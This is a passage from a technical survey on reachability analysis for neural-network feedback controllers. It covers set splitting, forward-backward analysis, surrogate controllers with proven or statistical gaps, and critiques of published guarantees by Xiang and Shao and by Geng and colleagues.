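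Zhang and colleagues also analysed an airplane model with twelve state variables, six of which vary initially between 0 and 1. They limited each of these six to the range from 0.9 to 1, which reduced the initial set to a millionth of its volume. All the computed states left the safe region. A small part of the initial set is enough to show that the controller is unsafe, because it has to be safe from every initial state.

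### Working from both ends

A tool can also shorten the chain by computing some of the steps backward from the unsafe set. FABRIC, a strategy Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, takes F steps forward from the initial set and B steps backward from the unsafe set, where F + B equals the horizon. The backward enclosure contains every state from which the system may enter the unsafe set within B steps. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last of them also avoids the backward enclosure.

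For a goal set, the backward calculation must instead return only states that are certain to reach the goal whatever the disturbance, and the forward set must lie inside the result. Akinwande and colleagues find such states by sampling, fit a large box among them, and use a forward analysis to confirm that the whole box leads to the goal.

A program cannot run a ReLU network in reverse, because many inputs give the same output. FABRIC therefore leaves the current state unknown, requires the next state to lie in the target set, and has a solver find the limits of the current state. It describes the plant with bounds from *Polyhedral Enclosures*, which succeed OVERT's and can also enclose functions of several variables. Constructing these bounds requires a range for the unknown state, so FABRIC starts with the whole region in which the system may operate. It computes a box from this range,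 uses the box as the new range, and repeats until the box's volume hardly changes.

Over five backward steps, this refinement reduced the volume of the enclosure by a factor of about 3.5 for a unicycle model and about 200 for an aircraft attitude model. The attitude model has six state variables, so a factor of 200 in volume corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 in each direction.

Akinwande and colleagues then compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone, using three controller sizes for each benchmark:

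| Benchmark | Forward and backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 10–17 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

One forward analysis is enough to answer both questions, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. FABRIC's two runs together were still 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as the forward analysis on the unicycle, but took about twice as long on the attitude model. On the unicycle, FABRIC replaced only the last three forward steps, which suggests that those steps take up most of the forward analysis's time. The comparison measures only time, so it doesn't show whether FABRIC can prove properties that a forward analysis cannot.

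### Why smaller pieces give tighter sets

In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), Everett, Habibi and colleagues took the opposite approach. They enclosed the set at every step, but made each step very fast and used part of the time saved to split the set. They bounded the controller's output between two linear functions of the state. To find each limit of the next set, they replaced the controller with whichever function pushes the state further in that direction. If the plant is linear, each limit is then the maximum of a linear function over a box, for which they gave an explicit formula.

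The cart from the previous section, whose new velocity is v − max(p + v, 0), illustrates the calculation. With p between 0 and 2 and v between −1 and 1, the neuron's input z = p + v runs from −1 to 3. The linear functions z and 0.75(z + 1) enclose the ReLU, which gives

new velocity ≤ v − (p + v) = −p ≤ 0
new velocity ≥ v − 0.75(p + v + 1) ≥ −2.5

The true range of the new velocity is −2 to 0, and the tool can recover it by cutting the range of positions in half. In the half with p between 1 and 2, z is never negative, so the ReLU is linear and the new velocity is exactly −p, between −2 and −1. In the other half, z runs from −1 to 2, the upper line flattens to 2(z + 1)/3, and the bounds are −1.67 and 0. Together the two halves give the exact range. If the tool halves the range of velocities instead, one piece still has a lower bound of −2.33, which is below the true minimum.

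Splitting also reduces dependency loss, because each state can then be paired only with control actions from its own piece. In the loop x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k with u_k = −0.5x_k, adding the separate ranges of x and u turned the interval [−1, 1] into [−1.5, 1.5]. If the tool first cuts [−1, 1] into ten equal pieces, the union of the results is [−0.6, 0.6], close to the true [−0.5, 0.5].

How much splitting helps over many steps depends on whether the tool merges the pieces again. If it follows each piece separately to the end, every piece grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. After ten steps the union extends 5.8 to either side, compared with 58 without splitting, so ten times the computation delays the growth by fewer than six steps. If the tool instead merges the pieces after each step and divides the result into ten new ones, the half-width is multiplied by 0.6 at each step and is 0.006 after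 ten. Three pieces per step would be enough to make the set shrink.

Merging works here because the union of neighbouring intervals is an interval. In the rotating-square example, merging would bring back the wrapping effect, because the tool would again have to put a box around the whole rotated square. Keeping the pieces separate is better for that system, since the box around each small square has less surplus.

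### The number of pieces

If a tool divides each of n coordinates into p parts, it gets p^n pieces. Ten parts per coordinate give 100 pieces in two dimensions and a million in six. The pieces are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel, but their number still grows exponentially with n.

The width threshold from the section on error growth can put a lower limit on p. In the example there, a set had to be narrower than 0.2 to shrink. An initial set of width 1 would need at least six parts per coordinate, or 36 pieces in two dimensions and 46,656 in six.

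When neither tool splits the set, the method of Everett and colleagues gives looser bounds than Reach-SDP, an earlier method that uses a more computationally demanding kind of optimisation. With splitting, they report sets with a fifth of Reach-SDP's excess, computed in 1/150 of the time. They also applied their method to a system with 270 state variables. Halving the set along every coordinate of such a system would produce about 10^81 pieces, so a tool can split it along only a few coordinates.

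Tools can keep the number of pieces down by splitting unevenly. A tool can divide only the pieces whose enclosures touch the unsafe set, since the others need no further work. It can also look for the coordinate whose division tightens the bounds most, as in the cart example. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a growth estimate to decide where and when to split, which can save work in loops where trajectories spread apart only in some regions or for part of the time.

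Splitting can also make the controller's task easier. When Nath and colleagues used their small tracking controller to steer a large initial set along a single path, the enclosure grew too large. They then divided the initial set into a grid and gave each cell its own path. If the obstacles move, the program can reuse the resulting sets and determine in only about 0.12 seconds which cells are still safe. Nath and colleagues note that a regular grid works best in low dimensions.

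### One more step or one more split

Suppose a tool divides the rotating square into ten parts per side and encloses each of the 100 pieces at every 10° step, without merging the boxes. After a full turn, each box is 200 times as wide as the original piece, and together the boxes span about 21 times the width of the original square. Unrolling four steps at a time gives almost the same result, 22 times the width, without any splitting.

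The rotation contains no neural network, so unrolling it takes little computation. With a ReLU controller, each additional step in an exact analysis can multiply the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs by 2^u, where u is the number of unstable ReLUs in that step. Splitting the set in half along one coordinate doubles the number of problems, and splitting it along all n coordinates multiplies the number by 2^n. In two dimensions, splitting along both coordinates therefore usually takes less computation than unrolling another step, but in twelve dimensions, splitting along every coordinate creates 4,096 pieces.

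The two methods also remove different errors. Unrolling keeps the surplus of one box out of the next step's starting set, but it cannot improve a poor linear bound on a neuron. Splitting improves that bound and reduces the surplus of each box, but the surplus still grows from step to step.

Splitting the set can also reduce the computation needed for unrolling, because a smaller set leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. Suppose that five unrolled steps contain 100 unstable ReLUs and that halving the set along one coordinate leaves 90 in each half. The worst case falls from 2^100 combinations to 2 × 2^90, a reduction by a factor of 512. By this measure, a split is worthwhile if each half has at least two fewer unstable ReLUs than the whole set.

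## Replacing the controller by a smaller one with a proven gap

Unrolling and splitting take more computation the more neurons the controller has, because each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. A tool can reduce this computation by analysing a smaller network instead. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, compress the controller π into a small network s and prove a bound on the difference between their outputs. They then run the reachability analysis with s and enlarge its output set by the bound at every control step. The original controller π still steers the car.

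### A network that computes the difference

The bound is a surrogate gap. Xiang and Shao call it ρ and define it as the largest distance between the two outputs for the same input, over a set U of inputs:

ρ = max |π(x) − s(x)| over all x in U

To compute it, they join the two networks into one whose output is π(x) − s(x):

1. The first layer contains the first-layer neurons of both networks, which all read the same input.
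2. In the following layers, each half keeps its own weights, and every weight between the halves is zero.
3. If s has fewer layers than π, additional layers pass its values on unchanged until both halves are equally deep.
4. A final layer subtracts the output of s from the output of π.

Any tool that encloses the output of a network can now bound ρ, but dependency loss can make the bound much too large. If π and s both return −0.5x for x between −1 and 1, the true gap is zero. A zonotope gives this answer, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1.

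The joint network contains all of π, so enclosing its output usually takes at least as much computation as enclosing the output of π over the same set. A surrogate therefore saves little computation if the tool uses it only once.

In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022), Xiang and Shao applied the same construction to 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They replaced each network's six hidden layers of 50 neurons with two layers of 10 and checked one safety property of the output, without a control loop. Of the 27 networks, 24 have the property. Using the surrogates, they proved it for the 18 networks with gaps of at most 0.0254, but not for the six with gaps of 0.0369 or more. The check was also inconclusive for the three unsafe networks, since an overlap between the enlarged output set and the unsafe set does not prove that the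 original network is unsafe.

The published times total 2,238 seconds for the original networks and 13 seconds for the surrogates. But the nine undecided networks still need the original analysis, which takes 1,792 seconds, so the total saving is only about 19 per cent. It is this small because several of the networks that took longest to verify also had the largest gaps. The saving would be smaller, or disappear, if the times included computing the gaps.

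### The cruise control with ten neurons

In a control loop, the tool computes ρ once and can then use s at every step. Xiang and Shao tested this over 3 s on a version of the adaptive cruise control in which the network reads its inputs every 0.01 s, which gives 300 control steps. The leading car starts between positions 94 and 96, a much narrower range than in the competition.

A network with two layers of 5 neurons replaced the original controller, which had five layers of 20. The value of ρ was 1.0234. CORA computed the motion of the cars, and an interval-based tool enclosed the network's output. The running time fell from 12.355 seconds to 1.099 seconds, a factor of about 11.

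Xiang and Shao describe the computation of ρ as a one-time task, but they don't report how long it took in this case or which input set it covered. If it took more than about 11 seconds, a single analysis would have been faster with the original network. The surrogate would still save time if an engineer checked the same controller for many initial sets or safety distances.

### Why half the gap is not enough

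Xiang and Shao state that every output of π lies within ρ/2 of the output set of s, and their algorithm enlarges that set by a ball of radius ρ/2. The ρ/2 bound does not follow from their definition of ρ.

Suppose the controller π and its surrogate s satisfy π(x) = s(x) + ρ for every input x. If s takes all values between 0 and 1, π takes all values between ρ and 1 + ρ. Enlarging the output set of s by a ball of radius ρ/2 gives a set that ends at 1 + ρ/2 and misses every output of π above that value, so the ball must have radius ρ.

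In the ACAS Xu study, Xiang and Shao correctly add and subtract the full gap. Their 2023 version of the cruise-control paper still has ρ/2 in both the proposition and the algorithm.

The tool can sometimes halve the radius by first shifting the surrogate's output. The joint network gives the sign of the difference π(x) − s(x) as well as its size. If the difference always lies between 0 and ρ, adding ρ/2 to the output of s brings it within ρ/2 of π. Shifting does not help if the difference ranges from −ρ to ρ.

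With the radius as published, the method is not sound and could declare an unsafe controller safe. The reported sets for the cruise control are probably still valid, because Xiang and Shao also analysed the original network and report that the surrogate's set of distances between the cars contains the original's. The original analysis needs no inflation, so any set that contains its result is also an enclosure. However, confirming this required the analysis that the surrogate was meant to replace. Using the full radius would make the sets wider but should hardly affect the running time.

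### Inputs outside the tested set

The gap ρ holds only for inputs in U. In the cruise control, the ranges of speeds and distances can widen over the 300 steps. The algorithm uses ρ without checking whether the inputs are still in U.

A tool could easily add this check before each step. If the inputs leave U, someone has to compute a new gap for a larger set and start again. The new gap is at least as large as the old one, and a larger gap widens the reachable sets further, so the inputs may leave the new U as well.

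*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) builds the small network for one input set instead of a fixed U. The method merges neurons that behave alike on that set, such as sigmoid neurons whose outputs are all close to 1, and bounds the resulting error. If the reduced network is safe on that set, so is the original. A closed-loop tool could repeat the reduction at every step, as it does with polynomials, but it would lose the advantage of computing the gap only once.

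### What inflation loses

A constant ρ also fails to capture how the error depends on the state. For example, in the loop x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, a controller −0.5x and a surrogate −0.45x differ by −0.05x, which shrinks as x approaches 0. For x between −1 and 1, the largest difference is 0.05, so ρ = 0.05, and the tool allows an error of up to 0.05 in either direction at every step.

Even if the tool keeps the link between x and the surrogate's output, the half-width r of its enclosure follows

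r_{k+1} = 0.55r_k + 0.05

and never falls below about 0.11. The true half-width is 0.001 after ten steps. The tool therefore cannot prove that the state gets within 0.1 of zero, although both the original loop and the surrogate's loop get there in a few steps.

One remedy is to compute gaps for several nested regions in advance. The gap is only 0.01 for x between −0.2 and 0.2, and using this smaller gap once the enclosure fits into that region lowers the limit to about 0.022.

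Xiang and Shao's algorithm also loses the link between the state and the surrogate's output, because it passes the set of states and the set of control actions to the plant solver separately. In this example, r would follow r_{k+1} = 1.45r_k + 0.05 and grow without bound.

### Decision trees with no gap

A surrogate with exactly the same output as the controller needs no inflation. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) shows how to build smaller equivalent networks, but notes that requiring exact equivalence limits how far a network can shrink. Another option is to change the form of the controller, though its description may grow.

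*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts ReLU networks into decision trees. The network scores each action in a short list, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. A small gap is of little use here, because two controllers that disagree differ by a whole action.

The conversion starts with the entire input space and divides it step by step:

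1. If a ReLU can be either on or off in the current region, the algorithm adds a node that tests which is the case. The test is a linear inequality in the network's inputs.
2. Once every ReLU is fixed, the scores are linear functions of the inputs. If more than one action can still have the highest score, the algorithm adds a node that compares two of the scores.
3. When one action wins everywhere in the region, the algorithm adds a leaf with that action.

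The algorithm uses a linear program to check whether any input can reach a branch, and leaves the branch out if none can. In one of their examples, the network has one hidden neuron, which returns max(x₁, 0), and the three scores are 0.001, 0 and max(x₁, 0). The tree first tests whether x₁ is positive and, if so, whether it exceeds 0.001. It has three leaves, two of which choose the first action.

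Chang and colleagues prove that the tree's size grows at most polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 16 for two inputs and by 256 for four. Every conversion in their tests took less than 60 seconds.

They compared the two forms on two standard control tasks: driving a car with a weak engine out of a valley, and balancing a pole on a cart. For the car, one-shot analysis of even the network with a single hidden neuron exceeded the time limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for horizons above 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, the analysis reached this limit only above 64 steps. For the pole, no controller in either form could be analysed within the limit beyond 10 steps.

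Chang and colleagues also tested a recursive analysis, which encloses the set in a box after every one or two steps. The trees made this analysis up to 21 times as fast for the car over 200 steps, but at most twice as fast for the pole over 25 steps. The speedup increased with the number of layers in the network.

The tree speeds up the analysis but does not make the boxes tighter, because it computes the same function as the network. Error accumulates as before, and Chang and colleagues note that discrete actions tend to amplify it. If surplus states extend a box across the boundary between two actions, the next box has to cover the results of both. A user could use the time saved to unroll more steps between boxes.

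### A network in place of a safety filter

A surrogate can also replace a controller that is not a neural network. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) studies safety filters, which correct the actions of an existing controller. The filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. At each moment, the filter computes the smallest correction that keeps h from decreasing faster than an allowed rate. This rate shrinks to zero at the boundary, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

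However, the filter can prevent the system from reaching its goal. In one example, a robot moves in a plane towards (0, 0), and a circular obstacle of radius 1 is centered at (2, 0). A robot that starts behind the obstacle may get stuck at (3, 0). Reachability analysis can show which initial sets lead to the goal and which lead to (3, 0).

The filter's output is the solution of an optimisation problem, and this solution is difficult to enclose for a whole set of states. Ajeyemi and colleagues train a neural network to imitate the filter so that they can use existing tools such as CROWN. The surrogate is large, with 400 neurons in each hidden layer, but it is easier to analyse than the optimisation problem.

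They account for the gap once, by analysing the surrogate's loop without inflation and enlarging only the final sets. At time t, the original's trajectory and the surrogate's are at most ℓ·ε(e^(ct) − 1)/c apart, where ε is the gap, ℓ bounds how strongly the action affects the motion, and the constant c bounds how fast trajectories separate. Their theorem also allows c to vary over time.

For the robot, computing boxes from 12 initial sets over a 10-second horizon took about 2.15 seconds, and enlarging them took another 0.02 seconds. The robot's simulated trajectories stayed inside the enlarged boxes. In a second example with a position, a velocity and two safety constraints, the computation for nine initial sets took 2.7 seconds.

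These results are not yet proofs, partly because the gap was measured only at the training points. The values for ε, 0.19 and 0.26, are the largest errors at those points, which number about 99,000 in one case and 91,000 in the other. The error could be larger between them.

The growth rate c also underestimates how fast the error can grow. CROWN encloses the network between two parallel linear functions, Cx plus a lower offset and Cx plus an upper one. Ajeyemi and colleagues calculate c from the slope C and assume that the offset depends only on time. But the offset also depends on the state, so the network can be steeper than C.

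The effect appears in a loop with one ReLU, x′ = −x + max(x, 0), where x starts between −1 and 1. Positive states do not move, so a constant error of ε in the action shifts them by ε in one second. The theorem's bound is only about 0.85ε, because the slope C is between 0.5 and 0.73 during this second, while the ReLU's slope for positive x is 1. A sound version of the theorem would have to derive c from the network's actual slopes, which would usually give a larger bound.

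### How large the gap may be

Suppose that the surrogate's enclosure, computed without inflation, stays at least a distance m from the unsafe set. The proof carries over to the original controller if the drift between their trajectories is smaller than m at every step up to T. With L and M as in the earlier recurrence, where L limits how much one turn of the loop stretches distances and M how much an error in the action changes the next state, this holds if

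ε < m(L − 1)/(M(L^T − 1))

or, for L = 1, if ε < m/(M·T). With m = 1 and M = 0.1, the gap must be smaller than the following values:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.0086 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00007 |

If L = 0.9, a coarse surrogate with a gap of 0.9 is good enough for any horizon. If L = 1.1, a gap of 0.1 allows a proof over 25 steps, and a gap of 0.01 extends the proof to only 48 steps.

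For the cruise control, the equations of motion show how much the gap can reduce the margin. If the command is too high by the full ρ = 1.0234 throughout, and we ignore drag and any correction by the controller, then after 3 s the following car is 3.3 further forward and 2.6 faster than it would be without the error. The higher speed increases the required distance by 3.6, so the margin shrinks by 6.9 in total. The margin starts at 30.7 or more, and the leading car's braking reduces it by about 6.5 in this time. The surrogate is therefore probably accurate enough for the 3 s horizon, even with the full error of ρ. After 5 s the gap would reduce the margin by 17, and after 10 s by 60, about twice the initial margin. A proof over a longer horizon would have to account for the controller's corrections or use a surrogate with a smaller gap.

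An engineer can also choose the gap first and design the controller around it. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) do this in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* for a controller that plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. They train a neural network to replace it because the network responds faster. In this case, the guarantee passes from the original controller to the surrogate.

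To allow for the gap, the planner keeps a safety distance from its limits. For the state n steps ahead, this distance is M·ε(L^n − 1)/(L − 1), where L now describes the plant alone with the action held fixed. The planner replans from the actual state at every step, so n never exceeds the length of the plan. The safety distance therefore does not grow as the system runs, but if the plan is long, it can become too large for the planner to find a solution.

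The network must then stay within ε of the planner. Let ε_D be its largest error at the training points, and let L_π and L_s be Lipschitz constants of the planner and the network. The bound holds at a state if some training point lies within a distance of

(ε − ε_D)/(L_π + L_s)

With ε = 0.1, ε_D = 0.02 and both constants equal to 5, this distance is 0.008. Covering a four-dimensional box of side 1 this densely takes about 16 million training points, if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The planner would have to solve its optimisation problem once for each point, before the network goes into operation.

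The nearest training point must also lie in the same region of smooth behaviour as the state, because the planner's output can change abruptly between regions. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage alone does not ensure this. They also suggest finite differences as one way to obtain L_π, but these only estimate it, and the gap may exceed ε if the estimate is too low.

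## State-based stand-ins for image controllers, with a statistical gap

Xiang and Shao's joint network, which bounds the gap between two controllers, works only if both read the same inputs. A camera-based controller reads thousands of pixels, while its small stand-in reads only a few state variables, and no equation maps the state to the image. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) therefore measure the gap on sampled runs. The reachable sets computed for the stand-in are still guaranteed, but extending them to the image controller relies on a statistical estimate of the gap.

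### Why images defeat the set-based tools

The image controllers in *Bridging Dimensions* take a velocity and a 64 × 64-pixel image, for a total of 4,097 inputs. To fit a polynomial of degree 1 in each pixel, ReachNN would have to run the network at 2^4096 (about 10^1233) grid points. Tools that analyze the network layer by layer don't need a grid, but they still need a set of images as input.

A box is a poor choice for this set because it includes many pictures that cannot occur. Suppose a row of the picture shows a dark pole, one pixel wide, on a white background, and the pole may be at any of ten pixels. Each of these pixels may be dark or white, so the box has to include all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, plus every shade of grey. Only ten of these pictures can occur. The others show several poles or none, and the bound on the controller's output has to cover them too.

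Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, estimated how much of the excess comes from the image. They studied four systems over 20 steps, using a second network to generate the images from the state. They replaced the computed bounds on the action with the range found by dense sampling and measured how much the sets narrowed. Depending on the system, the image part caused 36 to 62 per cent of the excess for initial boxes with 1 per cent of the full width, and 83 to 96 per cent for boxes with 10 per cent.

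### Training the stand-in

Knowledge distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. *Bridging Dimensions* runs the image controller from randomly chosen initial states and records the state and action at every step. It then trains the small network to produce the same action from the state alone. Recording the true state requires extra sensors or human labels, so in practice the data would come from a test facility.

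The network is also trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, because a network that reacts less sharply to its input usually yields tighter reachable sets. This can conflict with imitation, since copying a sharp reaction requires a large Lipschitz constant. At each training step, the program computes one direction that reduces the imitation error and another that reduces the Lipschitz constant. If the directions are less than 90° apart, it moves halfway between them and improves both. Otherwise, it moves along the component of the first direction perpendicular to the second, which reduces the imitation error and leaves the Lipschitz constant almost unchanged.

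The resulting stand-ins have two layers of 20 neurons, small enough for POLAR, which encloses their reachable sets with Taylor models. If simulations succeed from some region but the proof fails, Geng and colleagues check the gap. If the gap is too large, they divide the region and train a more accurate stand-in for each part. If it is small, they retrain the stand-in with a smaller upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. This nearly always tightened the reachable sets in their tests, but it can increase the gap.

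### From 60 runs to a bound

Geng and colleagues divide the initial set into regions and draw 60 starts at random from each. From every start they run the loop once with the image controller and once with the stand-in, and record one of two numbers:

- The trajectory gap is the greatest distance between the two runs at the same time step, where distance means the sum of the differences in all coordinates.
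- The action gap is the greatest difference between the two controllers' actions.

Conformal prediction turns the 60 numbers into a bound for a new run. The new run's gap comes from the same procedure as the other 60, so it is equally likely to take any of the 61 places when all the gaps are put in order. It is therefore no larger than the 58th smallest of the 60 with a probability of at least 58/61, or 95.1 per cent. The 57th smallest would give only 93.4 per cent. In general, for k runs and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the gap with rank

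r = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With α = 0.05, at least 19 runs are necessary, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest gap.

The argument holds for any distribution of the gaps, but it requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Nath and colleagues point out that data from feedback loops often violate this condition. Successive steps of one run violate it because each state depends on the one before. Geng and colleagues avoid the problem by recording only the largest gap of each run, since the runs start independently of each other.

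### Adding the gap once or at every step

The trajectory gap enlarges each of the stand-in's reachable sets once, after POLAR has computed them all. The action gap widens the range of control actions at every step, and the next step starts from the resulting larger set. The same choice exists for a proven gap, but calculating a bound on the drift between two runs requires a Lipschitz constant of the original loop, which is hard to obtain for an image controller. Measuring the drift avoids the need for this constant and includes any corrections the controllers make along the way.

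In the earlier example of a controller that stays within 0.01 of −0.5x, the trajectory gap would add at most 0.02 to either side of each set. The action gap would add 1.13 after ten steps if the tool did not link the errors in state and action.

The published algorithm computes the action gap differently from how it is defined. The definition compares the two controllers' actions along separate runs, so the gap includes the effect of drift between the runs. The algorithm evaluates both controllers on the states from the image controller's run, which isolates the imitation error. Either gap is valid for a tool that lets the errors in state and action vary independently, but the two can have different values.

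Geng and colleagues tested both methods on three simulated systems. The pendulum starts with an angle between 0 and 2 and an angular velocity between −2 and 0, and after 30 steps the angle must lie between 0 and 0.35. They measured gaps in 64 regions, each 0.25 wide, and then verified 40,000 cells, each 0.01 wide. They counted a cell as truly safe if ten random simulations from it all reached the goal. The mountain car has to climb a hill within 60 steps, and the cart-pole has to keep its pole nearly upright and its cart within limits for 20. The table gives the percentage of truly safe cells that each method verified:

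| System | Runs only | Trajectory gap, one stand-in | Trajectory gap, several | Action gap, one stand-in | Action gap, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66 | 47 | 79 | 6 | 41 |
| Mountain car | 47 | 72 | 72 | 11 | 27 |
| Cart-pole | 67 | 72 | 75 | 66 | 72 |

"Several" means four stand-ins for the pendulum and the cart-pole and ten for the mountain car. The "Runs only" method applies conformal prediction to the same runs and regions without reachability analysis.

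The trajectory gap did better than the action gap in every comparison and took almost the same time. The pendulum took 6.2 hours with the trajectory gap and 6.3 with the action gap. Geng and colleagues attribute the 6 per cent to the poor fit of a single stand-in, whose action gap was too large for a tight enclosure. The difference was smallest on the cart-pole, perhaps because errors had only 20 steps to grow. On the pendulum, using the runs alone verified more cells than using a single stand-in with either gap, so a stand-in is not always worth the effort.

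A further test added random errors to the state before generating the picture, so the picture no longer matched the true state. With several stand-ins and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the errors, the share of verified cells on the pendulum fell from 79 to 53 per cent with the trajectory gap and from 41 to 19 per cent with the action gap. On the cart-pole, the same errors lowered the shares from 75 to 63 per cent and from 72 to 60 per cent, respectively. On the mountain car, errors of 0.1 in position and 0.003 in velocity lowered them from 72 to 42 per cent and from 27 to 7 per cent. At least 97.5 per cent of the verified cells were truly safe in all these tests, so the noise mainly reduced coverage.

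### What the sampled gap guarantees

The 60 runs support the claim that, from one new start drawn at random from the same region, the image controller's run stays inside the inflated sets with a probability of at least 95 per cent. *Bridging Dimensions* makes a stronger claim in its theorems, that with the same probability the inflated sets contain the image controller's whole reachable tube, meaning its runs from every start in the region. The proof does not justify the step from a single run to all runs, and the stronger claim can be false.

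Suppose the image controller stays within 0.01 of the stand-in's run from 99 per cent of the starts in a region, but drifts away by 1 from the other 1 per cent, perhaps because of a reflection in the picture. The 58th smallest of 60 gaps is at most 0.01 unless three or more runs begin in that 1 per cent, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the inflated sets miss the runs that drift away, provided the sets are narrow compared with a drift of 1. The claim about a random start still holds, because 99 per cent of the runs stay inside. But the inflated sets contain the whole tube only about 2 per cent of the time, although the theorem gives a probability of at least 95 per cent.

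The guarantee applies to a region as a whole, so a "safe" verdict for a particular cell need not hold with 95 per cent probability, even for a random start within that cell. A pendulum region contains 625 cells, and 5 per cent of its area equals about 31 of them. The guarantee for the region would still hold if every run from those 31 cells left the inflated sets.

The theorems also extend the claim to all regions at once. This requires the bound to hold in every region, but the proof takes the union of these events, which only requires it to hold in at least one. If a random run from each of the 64 pendulum regions has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving its sets, the chance that all 64 runs stay inside is about 4 per cent. Keeping the total failure probability below 5 per cent by adding up the regions' failure probabilities would allow each region only 0.08 per cent. That takes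 at least 1,279 runs per region, or about 82,000 in total, whereas Geng and colleagues used 3,840 in total.

A single start drawn from the whole initial set needs no such correction, because it lies in only one region. Its run stays inside the inflated sets with a probability of at least 95 per cent. But up to 5 per cent of all starts may fail, and these failures may be concentrated in the verified cells. Truly safe cells made up about 36 per cent of the pendulum's initial set, and the best method verified 79 per cent of them, so it labelled about 28 per cent of the starts safe. The guarantee alone limits wrong labels among these to about 18 per cent, whereas Geng and colleagues state a limit of 5 per cent.

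The measured results were much better than this limit. In every test without noise, at least 96.2 per cent of the verified cells were truly safe, with the lowest figure coming from the mountain car with one stand-in and the trajectory gap. Each of the other verified cells contained a simulated run that missed the goal, so those verdicts were wrong, and a sound method would not have produced them.

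The guarantee also depends on which runs are drawn, because the 95 per cent is an average over all possible samples of 60 runs. For about 42 per cent of such samples, the 58th smallest gap covers less than 95 per cent of the starts in the region. Repeated training can make this worse. If the program measures the gap again after each round and stops once it is small enough, it is more likely to stop on a sample whose gaps happen to be small. Measuring the gap on a final set of runs that were not used in the training would remove this bias.

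Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from a fixed distribution weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification, and they suggest that a solver might one day compare the two networks exhaustively. They also assume that each state always produces the same picture. They say they tested few systems because of the work needed to set up both camera control and verification for the same system.

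### Tighter bounds and stronger guarantees since 2025

Some of the same researchers have since dropped the stand-in, first in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) and then in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), which extends the approach. It applies to systems in which one network estimates the state from the image and a separate controller acts on the estimate. The tool analyses this controller directly and treats the estimate as the true state plus an error. Only the bound on the error comes from sampled runs.

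The error often depends on where the system is, so Geng, Waite and colleagues divide the state space into regions and compute a bound for each. Because a run may pass through several regions, they choose failure probabilities for the regions that add up to 5 per cent, so that the bounds hold jointly along the whole run. Their theorem guarantees only that a randomly drawn run stays inside the sets, which does follow from the sampling. They also use separate runs to choose the regions and to compute the bounds.

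The estimation error enters the loop at every step, so it compounds as the action gap does. On a mountain car with blurred images, using seven regions kept the sets no wider than 0.115 over 90 steps. An earlier method, which sets one bound for each time step, achieved 0.177 at best. The tighter sets took 256 hours to compute, compared with 48 for the earlier method, because the tool must follow separate cases whenever a set crosses the boundary between two regions. With only two regions, the sets were wider than the earlier method's, reaching more than 0.43.

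*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) accounts for unlucky samples with a guarantee that has two probabilities. A new run stays inside all the sets with a probability of at least 1 − α, and this holds with confidence 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs. For the 60 runs above, using the largest gap instead of the 58th would give this kind of guarantee, because the probability that the largest gap covers less than 95 per cent of the starts is at most 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. The guarantee still applies only to the distribution that produced the data, so a new controller or a different distribution of starts requires new runs.

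*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) gives further evidence that a surrogate can improve on sampling alone. On a network with 784 inputs, 60 hidden layers and two outputs, and with the same statistical guarantee, a surrogate with measured inflation gave a more accurate output set than conformal prediction without a surrogate. The test covers a single pass through the network, with no control loop, and draws each of the network's inputs independently, so the inputs do not resemble camera images.

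*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) replaces the statistical bound with an assumption that the estimated state always lies within a fixed distance of the true state. The method works backward from the end of the horizon and computes, for each state, how close the worst possible run from that state comes to the unsafe set. If this value is positive, the state is safe. This avoids enclosing a set in a new shape at every step.

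For a neural controller, the analysis first bounds the actions the controller could take for any estimate within the allowed error, then assumes the worst action in that range. This is sound but can make the result more conservative than necessary. The guarantee covers every starting state in the verified set, as long as the estimation error never exceeds the assumed bound. If an engineer takes that bound from a sample of images, the guarantee becomes statistical again.

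## Generated images in place of the camera

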